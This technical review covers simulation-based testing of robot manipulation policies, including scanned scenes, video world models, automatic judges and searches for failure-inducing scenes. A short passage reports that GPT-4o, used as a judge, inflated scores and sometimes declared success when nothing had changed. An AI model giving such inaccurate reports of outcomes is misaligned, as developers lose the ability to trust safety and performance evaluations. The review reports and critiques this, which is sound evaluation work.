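PolaRiS's discs and meshes represent rigid objects, but homes also contain cloth, cables and cushions. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* describes a way to simulate some of these. The researchers scanned a laboratory table with a phone app, scanned each object separately, and filmed a person handling each object to measure how it bends. Their software represents the object as many small masses joined by springs. It moves the simulated object using the person's tracked hand positions and adjusts the stiffness of each spring until the simulated motion matches the video. In the simulator, the gripper holds the object by friction alone and stops closing when the contact force reaches a set limit. Many other simulators fix the object to the gripper, which makes every grasp succeed.

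The study closes the visual gap by adjusting the colours of the rendered images, without further training the policy. A phone camera and a robot's camera record the same scene in slightly different colours. To correct for this, the researchers photographed the table from the robot's fixed camera positions, rendered the scan from the same positions, and fitted a quadratic formula that converts the scan's colours to those of the robot's camera. Every policy learned only from real demonstrations, 39 to 60 per task, on the table used for the tests.

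The three tasks were packing a plush sloth into a small box, threading a rope through a clip, and pushing a T-shaped plastic block to a target position. The researchers tested four kinds of policy, each at several stages of training, with 16 to 27 starting positions per task. They then removed the colour conversion or the fitted physics to see what each contributed. Without fitted physics, all of a soft object's springs had the same stiffness, and the rigid block had altered friction. As a baseline, they built the rope and block tasks in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's general-purpose framework for robot learning.

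| Simulator | Toy: r | Toy: MMRV | Rope: r | Rope: MMRV | Block: r | Block: MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.944 | 0.076 | 0.901 | 0.174 | 0.915 | 0.108 |
| No colour conversion | 0.805 | 0.200 | 0.714 | 0.343 | 0.529 | 0.354 |
| No fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.241 | 0.832 | 0.248 | 0.905 | 0.100 |
| Isaac Lab | – | – | 0.237 | 0.270 | 0.649 | 0.196 |

For the rigid block, colour made nearly all the difference and the altered friction hardly any. This agrees with the PolaRiS experiment on the real arm, where images caused the whole loss of performance. For the toy sloth, wrong stiffness hurt the correlation more than wrong colours did. With the wrong stiffness, the sloth's limbs would not fit into the box, and the rope slipped before reaching the clip. A developer who scans a room for a robot that handles only crockery could reasonably spend the effort on images, but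 for laundry the stiffness probably needs measuring too.

The correlations are probably high partly because the checkpoints came from both early and late in training, which gave a wide spread of policies. The study's training curves are more persuasive. One policy's success at packing the toy peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot, so developers could have used the simulator to choose the right checkpoint. For two of the policy-task pairs, the simulated success rates followed the same trend as the real ones but at a different level. The soft-body study attributes this to remaining visual and physical errors and to the small number of rollouts.

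### SimFoundry and digital cousins

PolaRiS still needs a person to photograph objects and put the scene together. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates these steps from a single video. The software estimates depth in the first frame, and a vision-language model lists the objects. The software then cuts the objects out of the image one at a time, filling in the gap each leaves, until nothing is left in the foreground. An image-to-3D model turns each cut-out into a mesh, and another model finds the position and orientation at which the mesh best fits the depth data. The vision-language model assigns mass and friction. Finally, a physics engine runs until the objects have settled without overlapping.

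A drawer or a cupboard door needs a joint as well as a shape. The vision-language model looks at pictures of the object, lists the parts that should move, and writes code that places a hinge or a slide. The software records a video of the part moving in simulation, and another model grades the video for realism. The first model revises its code until the grade passes a threshold.

Reconstruction takes about five minutes per object. Ranawaka and colleagues compared the resulting shapes with the real ones using the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The automatic scenes scored 0.81 to 0.92, and three minutes of manual adjustment per object raised this to between 0.93 and 0.99. The scenes in their robot experiments had a few minutes of this adjustment. Copying the background automatically takes about 90 more minutes on one graphics card, because the software has to erase the foreground objects from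 the video and fill in what was behind them. Filming the room a second time with the objects cleared away avoids this and gives sharper surfaces, but someone must then line up the background by hand.

Across seven tasks, the mean correlation with real success was 0.911 and the mean MMRV was 0.018. Five ready-made policies ran without fine-tuning on four easier tasks, and three others, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations per task, ran on three harder ones. Each correlation therefore comes from only five or three policies. In other respects the test was stricter than PolaRiS's. The same networks ran in simulation and on the robot, with no training on simulated images, and a rollout counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. When Ranawaka and colleagues scored sub-tasks separately, the mean correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.95, which suggests that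 partial credit makes agreement easier.

They also report that PolaRiS's mean correlation was more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's on the same policies, but they ran PolaRiS without the fine-tuning that Jain and colleagues consider essential. The comparison is fair for someone who wants to test a policy exactly as it will run on the robot, but it does not show how well PolaRiS works when used as its designers intended.

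SimFoundry can also generate digital cousins, variations on a digital twin that keep what a robot can do in the scene but change other details. To make an object cousin, a vision-language model divides an object such as a mug into parts and proposes realistic changes to their shape, structure or surface. An image model then draws the altered mug, and the vision-language model rejects anything implausible. The prompt gives a banana with a hole in it as an example of what not to produce. A scene cousin rearranges objects by relations such as "left of", "on top of" or "inside", and can add clutter. For a task cousin, the vision-language model proposes a new task for the same objects and states its goal in a form the simulator can check.

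Ranawaka and colleagues used the cousins mainly to make training data. Adding object cousins raised the real-world success rate for putting an unfamiliar pot on a stove by 50 percentage points. The same variations would also work well as stress tests, because they represent the changes a robot meets in use.

### From laboratory tables to homes

None of these paired tests took place in an occupied home. PolaRiS's six scenes were at research institutions, labelled in the preprint as the University of Washington and Princeton. The soft-body study used one table. SimFoundry's tasks ran on a DROID set-up and a two-armed work station, and its software assumes that everything rests on a single flat surface, so it can't handle shelves or steps. PolaRiS comes closest to home conditions because its policies had no training data from the test scenes, whereas the soft-body study tested policies on the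 table where they were trained. Even so, tidy tables with a few chosen objects are simpler than a family kitchen.

A scan records the shape and colour of the surfaces visible to the camera. It doesn't record most of what determines whether a carton slips or a door sticks, such as mass and friction. PolaRiS calculates an object's mass from its volume and a default density unless the user enters a value. Jain and colleagues describe the friction and contact settings as Isaac Sim's defaults in one part of the paper and as measurements from the real system in another. The 20% variations in their robustness test are small compared with the errors a default density can produce. A full and an empty one-litre milk carton can look identical, but the full one weighs about a kilogram and the empty one a few dozen grams. An error of that size could change whether the carton falls, not just how long the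 grasp takes.

In PolaRiS the scanned background is a single fixed shape, so a cupboard door in it never opens. SimFoundry guesses the hinge from the object's appearance, and Ranawaka and colleagues acknowledge trouble with objects whose internal structure is hidden. If a robot has to reach inside a cupboard, the simulator must supply a plausible interior, with shelves and contents that may be quite unlike the real ones. SimFoundry's default 3D model also cannot represent transparent objects such as drinking glasses, although an alternative model can.

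Rooms change after they are scanned, but paired tests cannot measure how quickly a scan goes out of date, because they match the real scene to its copy. The way PolaRiS builds a scene does suggest which changes take the most work to reproduce. Movable objects are separate models, so a user can shift a pan in the editor in a few minutes, but a new mug needs new photographs and a new model. Furniture, unmodelled clutter and the light at the time of filming are part of the background, so changing them means filming again, with up to 20 minutes of work. Everyday changes probably matter most, given the harm that unfamiliar objects did in *A Practical Recipe*.

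Scene cousins are one way to test for such changes before they happen. In SimFoundry, a policy trained only on data from the exact copy of a scene never put a marker away in rearranged versions of it. Training on scene cousins as well raised its success rate to 16%. But the correlation of 0.911 comes from reconstructions of real scenes, so failures in the cousins may not match failures in the real room after its owners have moved things. Checking this would take repeated real trials, over weeks, in a room that people were using.

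## Video models used as simulators

A scan of a room doesn't capture the friction of a worktop, the weight of a carton or the inside of a cupboard, so a simulator built from it relies on default values or guesses. A video world model doesn't need these values. It can learn how a towel folds from recordings of towels folding, without anyone measuring the towel's stiffness. It also doesn't need a 3D model of each object. Mei and colleagues count the need for these models among the main drawbacks of physics engines, because good ones are expensive to make.

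New scenes are also quick to make. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing policies inside a video model, started with 175 sets of real starting images and used an image editor to move the robot into mine tunnels, aeroplane cabins, spacecraft and other places where testing would be difficult. Discarding bad edits left 746 usable scenes. The policies' scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with their ratings on real robots. Those ratings came from ordinary rooms, so the result shows that the policies' ranking stayed much the same in new surroundings, but not how often a policy would fail in a mine.

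Video models also take few resources to run. Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 rollouts in 100 hours on one kind of data-centre graphics chip, or about a minute and a half each. By comparison, *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what makes a video model a good tester of policies, reports that the developers of OpenVLA spent 100 hours of people's time on 2,500 real rollouts.

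A photograph can serve as a starting scene only if the policy also has a matching image from each of its cameras, including the one on the wrist, and the robot's joint angles at that moment. Video models are also less accurate in unfamiliar settings. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) found that a standard model's pixel error was about 2.5 times as high on videos from unfamiliar robot set-ups as on videos like those it was trained on. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned their video model on recordings of the robot and tasks they wanted to test. A developer may therefore avoid building 3D objects but still have to collect data on the real robot.

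### One rollout, step by step

Most current video world models are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it in several steps, running the network at each step. To save computation, they usually work on a compressed representation of each frame, called a latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

To test a policy π, the software alternates between the policy and the video model, here called M. In a simplified form of Wang and colleagues' notation, round t is

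$$A_t\sim\pi(A\mid h_t,g),\qquad f_t\sim M(f\mid h_t,A_t,g),\qquad h_{t+1}=(h_t,f_t)$$

Here hₜ is the history of camera images and robot states (such as joint readings), and g is the instruction. The policy chooses a chunk of actions Aₜ, and the video model generates fₜ, the images and states for the next few time steps. Adding fₜ to the history gives the policy its next input. Only the first images and the first state come from a real robot.

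In each round, RoboWorld's software adds up the joint velocities that the policy outputs to get new joint angles, then uses the arm's geometry to calculate where the gripper goes. From this path and the recent frames, the video model generates new frames for two fixed cameras and the wrist camera. It draws the three views as tiles of a single picture, which helps keep them consistent. ProWorld instead encodes each camera's images separately and labels them with a shared time, which gave clearly more accurate images than tiling in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

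RoboWorld calculates the joint readings from the policy's commands, so its arm always ends up where the policy sent it, even if a cupboard door would have stopped a real one. ProWorld predicts the joint readings along with the images, so the policy can in principle notice that a movement fell short. Rollouts last 30 seconds in RoboWorld, while in ProWorld they take about 25 rounds for short tasks and more than 80 for most of the longer ones. A person or a vision-language model then judges from the generated video whether the robot completed the task.

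Some studies replay recorded actions in a video model. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their video model the complete sequence of actions from a finished rollout and asked people whether the generated video ended in success. This is a good way to check whether the model generates the right outcome for a given set of movements. But the policy never reacts to the generated images, and someone must already have run it elsewhere to get the actions, so replay is a poor way to find out how a new policy would behave in a new kitchen.

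### How errors build up

During training, a video model usually predicts each frame from real earlier frames, but in a rollout it has only the frames it generated. If it slightly smears the edge of a mug, it predicts the next frame from that smeared image, and the policy reacts to the smear as well.

Jeon and colleagues trained a video model in the usual way on 15-frame, low-resolution clips of an arm pushing objects, then had it generate 29 frames from one real frame and the recorded actions. Its mean squared pixel error was 0.062 over the first 14 frames and 0.119 over the remaining 15. Scardecchia and Yang ran their standard model for up to six times the length of its training clips, and its pixel error at the end of the longest rollouts was more than three times its ordinary level.

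Training the model on its own generated frames has the side effect of teaching it the wrong results of the robot's actions. Suppose a generated frame shows the gripper two centimetres too far to the left. The next frame in the recording shows it in the right place, so the model learns that the recorded action moved the gripper the intended distance plus two centimetres to the right. Jeon and colleagues found that methods of this kind produce plausible videos that follow the robot's actions less closely.

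The paper's own method, Step Forcing, is a compromise. The model removes noise from all frames at once in a single step, which takes little compute and produces slightly imperfect frames, and it learns to predict from those. In a fixed share of cases, it skips this step and learns from real frames with noise added, which keeps actions paired with their true effects. On the pushing videos, the error was 0.051 in the early frames and 0.078 in the later ones. Without the real-frame cases, the later error rose to 0.414, far worse than with ordinary training.

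Ma and colleagues reached a similar view from a much larger comparison, concluding that following the robot's actions consistently over a long rollout matters more than realistic frames. They sampled 324,000 short segments generated by video models that more than 100 teams had entered in a public competition. Each full rollout chains together 20 to 30 segments, so the sample amounts to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 rollouts. Three people scored each rollout from 0 to 3 against the real one. A rollout with the right outcome earned 3 if the video was also faithful and 2 if objects or movements were distorted. A rollout with the wrong outcome earned 1 if the video was stable and 0 if it was not. GigaWorld-1, the model they built on these findings, did 14.9% better than strong competitors on their main measure of agreement, though they designed both the measure and the model.

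### Agreement with real robots

In late 2025, Jain and colleagues tested PolaRiS, their system of scanned scenes, and found that open video models estimated policy performance poorly. Results published since then vary widely, even for the same video model.

| Test | Does the policy react to generated images? | Data compared | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues: RoboWorld | Yes | 8 policies, real-robot ratings | 0.989 |
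| Wang and colleagues: ProWorld | Yes | 12 policy-task pairs, real success rates | 0.95 |
| Same test: Cosmos 3 Nano | Yes | As above | 0.67 |
| Same test: Ctrl-World | Yes | As above | 0.33 |
| Scardecchia and Yang: standard model | Yes | 3 policies on 17 tasks, real success rates | 0.51 |
| Scardecchia and Yang: best model | Yes | As above | 0.62 |
| Li and colleagues: DreamTrue | No | 24 combinations of policy, task and setting, physics simulator | 0.96 |
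| Same test: Ctrl-World | No | As above | 0.86 |

RoboWorld's correlation is the most impressive, and it was measured with the same kind of robot and the same source of ratings, RoboArena, as in Jain and colleagues' work. Jeon and colleagues started each rollout from the first images of a real RoboArena trial, so the tasks and rooms were as varied as those behind the ratings. With eight policies, the 95% interval is still fairly tight, from about 0.94 to 0.998. But RoboArena ratings measure relative quality, not how often a policy fails. RoboWorld's scores also give credit for partial progress, and using plain success rates instead lowered the correlation to 0.901.

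ProWorld's test is closer to what a developer needs, because it compares success rates in generated video with success rates on real robots. It covers three policies on four tasks, with 200 real trials, or about 17 for each combination. With so few trials, a measured real success rate of 50% could easily be off by 20 points. Wang and colleagues adapted ProWorld to the robot and the tasks beforehand. They describe no such adaptation for the two models they compared it with, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano and Ctrl-World, a video world model from 2025, which probably explains some of the large difference in results. They also tested two policies on six harder tasks, including tying a knot, from RoboChallenge, a public benchmark on real robots, and report that generated success rates followed the real ones.

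Scardecchia and Yang used the procedure of WorldGym (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which was among the first to run VLAs in closed loop inside a video model. Three policies attempted 17 tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a vision-language model, judged success. The correlation across policies and tasks was 0.51, which is too weak to rely on for choosing between policies. Latents are usually trained only to reproduce each image, so Scardecchia and Yang then tried also training them to make the next latent easy to predict from the current one and the action. The correlation rose to 0.62, but this gain was no larger than the statistical uncertainty.

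Cutting the noise-removing steps from ten to two, a common way to save computation, made the difference much clearer. The standard model's correlation with real success fell to 0.21, while the model with predictable latents stayed at 0.67. A tester cannot judge this damage by eye. With two steps, a third model's images were almost as close to the real ones as the standard model's were with ten (an error of 0.198 against 0.194 on a measure designed to match human perception). Yet its correlation with real success was 0.15, against 0.51 for the ten-step standard model.

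Jain and colleagues' finding therefore still holds for at least some of the models they could have used. Ctrl-World in particular did badly in Wang and colleagues' closed-loop test and far better in the DreamTrue test, which used replayed actions, but the two tests also used different robots and tasks. Later models trained specifically for policy testing can rank policies about as well as the scanned scenes do, but the evidence for each comes from the team that built it.

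### Automatic judges

A short program can score a rollout in a physics simulator, but a video model produces only images, which a person or another model has to interpret. People interpreted them in the Veo-based tests of Gemini Robotics policies and in the DreamTrue study. For thousands of rollouts, developers use vision-language models.

RoboWorld's judge is GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, which receives one frame per second, the instruction and a scale from 0 to 5. A completed task scores 5, near success scores 4, reaching the right object before the video breaks down on contact scores 3, and approaching the object scores 2. Jeon and colleagues chose this scale because a yes-or-no score would penalize the policy when the video model makes an object vanish. They also instructed the judge to use the wrist view only to spot such faults, which are most common there. When the judge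 used all three views to decide on success, the rank correlation with the real ratings dropped from 0.970 to 0.862.

The middle of the scale makes the scores less useful for stress-testing. Jeon and colleagues found that generated scenes are usually stable until the robot touches an object, which may then break up or become unrecognisable. The rollout still earns 3 out of 5, even though it is unknown whether the grasp would have held. A policy that always reaches the right mug but always drops it could therefore score well.

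GPT-4o also scored too generously. On about 100 rollouts that people scored as well, it gave about one point more on average, and it sometimes awarded success or near success when nothing in the scene had changed. This bias does little harm to a ranking if it affects every policy alike. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a similar ranking and a correlation of 0.944. But failure rates calculated from GPT-4o's scores will be too low, even if the video is perfect.

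### Missed grasps drawn as successful lifts

The most serious objection to these simulators is that they can hide the failures a tester is looking for. Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because people make them to teach robots what to do. A video model trained on them gets many thousands of examples of a gripper lifting an object, but few of a gripper closing on nothing. When a policy misses by a centimetre, the model may still generate video of the object rising. In closed-loop testing, the policy acts on that video and continues to the next stage as if the grasp had succeeded. The tester then misses the failure and can't find out whether the policy would have tried again.

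Wang and colleagues tried to correct this by training ProWorld on more failures. They replayed successful rollouts in GenieSim, a physics simulator, with the arm shifted slightly before the gripper closed, and the physics engine computed what happened to the object. They kept a replay as a missed grasp only if the object rose by less than a set height, at most 5 centimetres. Such failures made up 10% of the data for the final fine-tuning. The added failure data therefore came from the kind of simulator that ProWorld is meant to replace, though one set of simulated failures can serve for many later tests.

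To measure the effect of the failure data, Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to generated success rates y against real ones x, both in percent. The line was y = 0.76x + 18.41 without those data and y = 0.82x + 10.53 with them. For a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, the first line gives 26% and the second 19%. For one that succeeds 90% of the time, they give 87% and 84%. The inflation is therefore worst where policies do badly, and stress tests deliberately explore those conditions. Pearson's r rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. A vision-language model judged these rollouts, so part of the remaining inflation may come from the judge.

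The DreamTrue study compared two video models with a physics simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, one rollout at a time. Four VLAs made 240 attempts at three two-handed tasks in the simulator, and 96 succeeded. DreamTrue and Ctrl-World each generated a video from the actions of every attempt, and people judged the outcomes without knowing which model had made each video. The simulator gives a definite outcome for every rollout, but it cannot show how either model would compare with a real robot.

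| Outcome in the physics simulator | Ctrl-World video | DreamTrue video |
|---|---|---|
| 144 failures | 26 shown as successes | 12 shown as successes |
| 96 successes | 13 shown as failures | 11 shown as failures |
| Average error in success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Average overestimate | 5.42 points | 0.42 points |

Ctrl-World showed 18% of the failures as successes, and DreamTrue 8%. DreamTrue overestimated success only slightly on average because its 12 false successes nearly cancelled its 11 false failures. Its success rate for a particular task and setting was still off by 7 points on average. DreamTrue also had an advantage because its training data included other recordings from RoboTwin 2.0.

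Li and colleagues reduced DreamTrue's errors without collecting new robot failures. They altered the end point of recorded movements so that some grasps would miss, and had the model generate the result. No real video exists for the altered movements, but a person can still see that a scanner should not rise from a table when nothing is holding it. The researchers collected human judgements of such faults on about 45,000 videos, trained a vision-language model to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as a reward for fine-tuning the video model.

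In 160 test cases with altered movements, the share of videos in which objects responded implausibly to the robot fell from 48% to 6%. A composite of 15 standard measures of video quality hardly changed, going from 72.84 to 72.51. A model can therefore score well on standard video benchmarks and still mishandle nearly half of such cases. Plausibility is also a weaker test than accuracy, because a plausible video can show the gripper missing when the real gripper would have held on. Li and colleagues also warn that when the gripper hides the point of contact, the reward may favour videos that look right but are physically wrong.

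### Safety tests in the Veo simulator

Google DeepMind tested eight versions of its Gemini Robotics policy in Veo, its video model, which it adapted to follow robot actions and keep several camera views consistent. The tests covered five tasks with a two-armed robot, and the researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. They report that the simulator correctly predicted which versions would do better than others, both in familiar conditions and after edits to the scene, and which kinds of change would hurt performance most. These claims concern only relative performance. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, which limits the build-up of errors but excludes most household chores.

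The researchers also used the system to look for unsafe behaviour. They edited the starting images to create hazardous situations, ran the policies in closed loop, and watched for violations of physical safety, such as dangerous collisions, and of semantic safety, which depends on what the objects are and what they are for. For example, a policy that sets a plastic bowl on a hot hob violates semantic safety even if the movement is smooth and accurate.

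Video models may be better suited to finding bad decisions than to estimating failure rates. Whether a policy reaches towards a hand or chooses the wrong object is usually clear before the gripper touches anything, and Jeon and colleagues found that generated scenes are most stable during this period. Testing in video also avoids putting a real person's hand at risk. A bad decision in a generated scene is a good reason to investigate the policy further, even if the scene is not exactly right. A test without failures is much weaker evidence that the policy is safe, because the video model may have removed a hazard, for example by letting a glass stay upright after a knock that would have tipped it over.

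## Searching for conditions that cause failure

In the Veo tests, people imagined the hazards and edited them into the starting images. An automated search can find hazards instead, including some that a standard test misses. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs that succeeded in 96 to 98% of rollouts on ten standard pick-and-place tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Their searches found hundreds of scenes in which the same policies often failed at the same tasks, although only the object positions, lighting, colours and camera angles had changed.

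Ordinary sampling also takes more rollouts to find failures as policies improve. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for Go2, a four-legged robot, that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 rollouts. A tester would need about 2,800 rollouts to see one failure and about 280,000 to see a hundred. Household policies fail far more often, but a VLA with a 98.4% success rate on familiar tasks fails only about once in 60 rollouts, and a tester can learn little from a few such failures about what else could go wrong.

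### The search problem

Let θ be a list of numbers that describes a scene, such as the coordinates of each object, the lamp and the camera. For a policy π, the failure rate in that scene is

$$P^{\text{fail}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim\pi,\,\theta}\big[1-\mathrm{succ}(\zeta)\big]$$

where ζ is a rollout and succ(ζ) is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if not. An ordinary test estimates the average of this quantity over scenes, weighted by how often each scene occurs. A search looks for individual scenes where it is high:

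$$\max_{\theta}\;P^{\text{fail}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\mathcal{F}$$

Here 𝓕 is the set of scenes in which the task is still possible. If the search were not restricted to 𝓕, it would put the bowl out of the arm's reach and report a failure rate of 100%. The scene must also fit the instruction, since the robot cannot pick up "the bowl next to the plate" if the bowl and plate are at opposite ends of the table.

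The search should return failures that differ from one another, not just the scene with the highest failure rate, because a tester learns only one thing from ten versions of the same glare problem.

### Q-DEG: a varied collection of failures

Q-DEG, developed by Zhao and colleagues, is a quality-diversity method, which means it looks for many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one. Here a good solution is a scene that makes the policy fail.

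Each scene has 25 adjustable numbers, which set the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the light, and the colours of the tabletop and reflections. The evolutionary optimiser CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over these numbers. It draws eight scenes at a time, then shifts the distribution towards the scenes that scored well. If a scene no longer fits the instruction, a repair program moves the objects as little as possible to make it fit again. Larger corrections lower the scene's score more.

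The policy then attempts the task four times in each scene. If all four rollouts fail, the software sets the scene's failure rate to zero, because the task may no longer have been possible. Otherwise, the failure rate is the share of rollouts that failed.

Q-DEG uses the policy's internal representation of a scene to determine whether two failures differ. At the start of each rollout, it records the activity of the network's last hidden layer before the action output, which consists of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on the policy. Principal component analysis compresses these to two numbers, which keep about half of the variation. These two numbers place the scene in one cell of a 100-by-100 grid called the archive. The search is designed to maximise the sum, over all cells, of the highest failure rate found in each, so a second scene in the same cell adds nothing unless the policy fails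 more often in it than in the first.

The optimiser needs a more gradual signal than this, so each cell has a threshold t that starts at 0. A scene with estimated failure rate P scores P − t, and the threshold then changes to

$$t\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha\max(P,t),\qquad \alpha=0.1$$

Suppose the search keeps finding scenes in one cell where the policy fails 75% of the time. The first scores 0.75 and raises the cell's threshold to 0.075, so the next scores 0.675. After ten such scenes, another scores only 0.26, and a scene with a lower failure rate in an unexplored cell can score higher. When no new scene scores above zero, the optimiser restarts from a scene already in the archive.

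### What Q-DEG found

Zhao and colleagues gave each method 3,200 rollouts per policy, enough for 800 scenes. They counted a scene only if the policy both failed and succeeded at least once in its four rollouts. Random sampling did badly with both narrow and wide ranges. When the researchers varied the scenes slightly around their standard settings, the two stronger policies rarely failed. When they drew from the whole permitted range, policies often failed all four times, so the scene did not count. This wide sampling produced no qualifying scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5.

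A version of the search that maximised only the failure rate found about as many scenes as Q-DEG for the two weaker policies, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG's scenes looked more varied for all three policies, and Q-DEG also found more scenes for π0.5, the hardest policy to break. The table shows how often the unmodified policies succeeded in a sample of the scenes each method found.

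| Policy | Standard scenes | Slight random changes | Failure-only search | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 97% | 29% | 28% | 55% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 56% | 46% | 47% |
| π0.5 | 98% | 77% | 55% | 38% |

Searching helped most against the strongest policy. For π0-FAST, slight random changes produced harder scenes than Q-DEG did, so a developer with a fragile policy can probably start with random variation, which is simpler.

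The number of finds may be misleading because four rollouts is a small sample. A policy that really succeeds 90% of the time in a scene has a 34% chance of at least one failure in four, so many finds may be only slightly harder than usual. If the policy really succeeds only 10% of the time, all four rollouts fail 66% of the time and the search treats the scene as worthless, although that scene may be more important for a safety test. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted successful rollouts to retrain the policy on. A tester with a different aim could check in some other way whether a task is possible, for example by having a person steer the simulated arm.

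The retraining does show that the policy was capable of succeeding in many of the scenes the search found. Fine-tuning π0.5 on its own successful rollouts raised its success rate in held-out Q-DEG scenes from 38% to 82%, while its success rate in the standard scenes fell from 98% to 96%.

### Changing the shape of an object

Q-DEG moves objects but does not alter them. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search over shape instead. (Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.) For a policy π and an object with surface mesh M, they look for the deformation

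$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\;J\big(\pi,D_\theta(M)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_\theta(M)\in\mathcal{G}(M)$$

D_θ(M) is the deformed object, J is the policy's success in simulation, and 𝓖(M) is the set of physically plausible variations on the original.

A deformation moves a few points on the surface, called handles, while other points stay fixed. The software solves for the smoothest change to the rest of the surface, so pulling on a bottle's shoulder bends the area around it without tearing the mesh. GPT-4o chooses the handles. It receives four views of the object with 25 numbered points, and their 3D coordinates, and proposes groups of points whose movement would produce a believable object. Given a second prompt, it ranks the groups by plausibility and by how likely they are to make the robot fail. GPT-4o did poorly on industrial parts such as USB plugs, and the method lets a person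 choose the handles for those.

The search for handle movements needs no information about the policy's internals. It starts with a population of random deformations and tests each in many simulated attempts with different starting positions. It then copies the deformations that hurt performance most, moves a random subset of their handles slightly, and repeats the process. Changing only some handles at a time preserves the overall shape of a harmful deformation while refining its details.

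Goel and colleagues measured the largest relative drop in success, so a policy that goes from 80% to 20% has dropped by 75%. For a program that chooses grasps on 22 everyday objects, the mean drop was 76%. Two plug-insertion policies dropped by 67% and 78% with handles chosen by GPT-4o. A drawer-opening policy dropped by 62% with GPT-4o's handles and by 99% with handles that a person chose. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the worst result among all the shapes tried, and some of those results were probably bad luck.

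Random deformations of randomly chosen handles reduced grasping success by 63%, so most of the full method's 76% drop did not depend on clever searching, though the full method took fewer rounds. Large distortions were also unnecessary, since grasping success still dropped by 58% when the average handle movement was capped. The shapes produced under that cap were hardly more complex than the originals.

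They then 3D-printed four of the deformed objects and tested them with real arms.

| Object | Real trials per shape | Original, real | Deformed, real | Deformed, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first shape | 40 | 90% | 22.5% | 25% |
| USB plug, second shape | 40 | 90% | 55% | 45% |
| Mustard bottle | 20 | 80% | 30% | – |
| Screwdriver | 20 | 90% | 35% | – |

All four shapes also reduced the real robots' performance, by margins that are unlikely to be due to chance. The second plug caused a relative drop of 39% on the real arm, compared with 53% in simulation. The drop on the real arm was below the 50% threshold that the researchers use to define a catastrophic failure.

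The plug test was also easier for the simulator to match than a test with manufactured plugs would have been. Simulators often split a complicated shape into simple convex pieces to calculate contact, and the researchers printed the deformed plugs from that simplified version, partly to match the simulation. The real plugs therefore had the same geometry as the simulated ones, which removed one possible source of disagreement. The results are good evidence that the simulator got the contact forces roughly right, but weaker evidence about how well it would predict problems with a badly moulded plug from a shop.

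### Generating whole rooms

Q-DEG and geometric red-teaming start from an existing model of a scene or object. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) generates complete rooms and houses from a written description. Unlike digital cousins, which vary a scanned room, it needs no scan.

It first lays out the walls, doors and windows, then adds furniture, things on the walls and ceiling, and finally the small objects on each shelf and table. At every stage, one AI agent proposes changes, another criticises them, and a third decides whether to continue, stop or go back to an earlier version. For most objects, an image model draws a picture, another model turns it into a 3D shape, and a vision-language model estimates the object's mass and friction. Cupboards and other things with moving parts come from a library, because the researchers found that generative models do not yet produce reliable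 hinges and slides. At the end, the software separates overlapping objects and lets everything settle under simulated gravity.

SceneSmith's rooms contain 71 objects on average, against 11 to 23 for earlier generators. The higher count matters for testing because clutter is a large part of what makes a real kitchen difficult. When the physics simulation runs, 96% of the objects stay in place. In comparisons with the earlier generators, 205 people chose SceneSmith's rooms as more realistic 92% of the time.

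To turn this into a test, a language model reads a task such as "pick a fruit and place it on a plate" and writes varied descriptions of rooms that contain a fruit and a plate, with the fruit initially off the plate. After the rollout, another agent queries the positions of objects, looks at rendered images and decides whether the robot succeeded. It agreed with people on 299 of 300 judgements, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems because about nine in ten of the correct answers were "not done", including those for the 100 rooms before the robot had moved.

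Pfaff and colleagues then compared a standard pick-and-place program with a deliberately worse version in 100 generated rooms. The worse version had no limits on sudden gripper movements and no extra clearance around obstacles. The standard version succeeded in 16 rooms and the worse one in 12. Pfaff's team concludes that the system "can detect meaningful differences in policy quality".

The results do not support this. If the two sets of rollouts were independent, the 4-point difference would have a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, giving a 95% interval from about −6 to +14. Two identical policies that each succeeded 14% of the time would differ by at least 4 points nearly half the time. Testing both versions in the same rooms helps by cancelling out differences in room difficulty, but not enough. In the most favourable case, the standard version succeeded in every room where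 the worse one did and in four more. If the versions were equally good, all four differences would favour the same version one time in eight.

The standard version succeeded two more times than the other version with a drinks can, once more with a cup and once more with a water bottle. With the fruit, both succeeded 3 times out of 25. Detecting a true difference between success rates of 16% and 12% four times out of five would take about 1,200 independent rooms per version. A better program would also have helped, since both versions failed at least 84% of the time.

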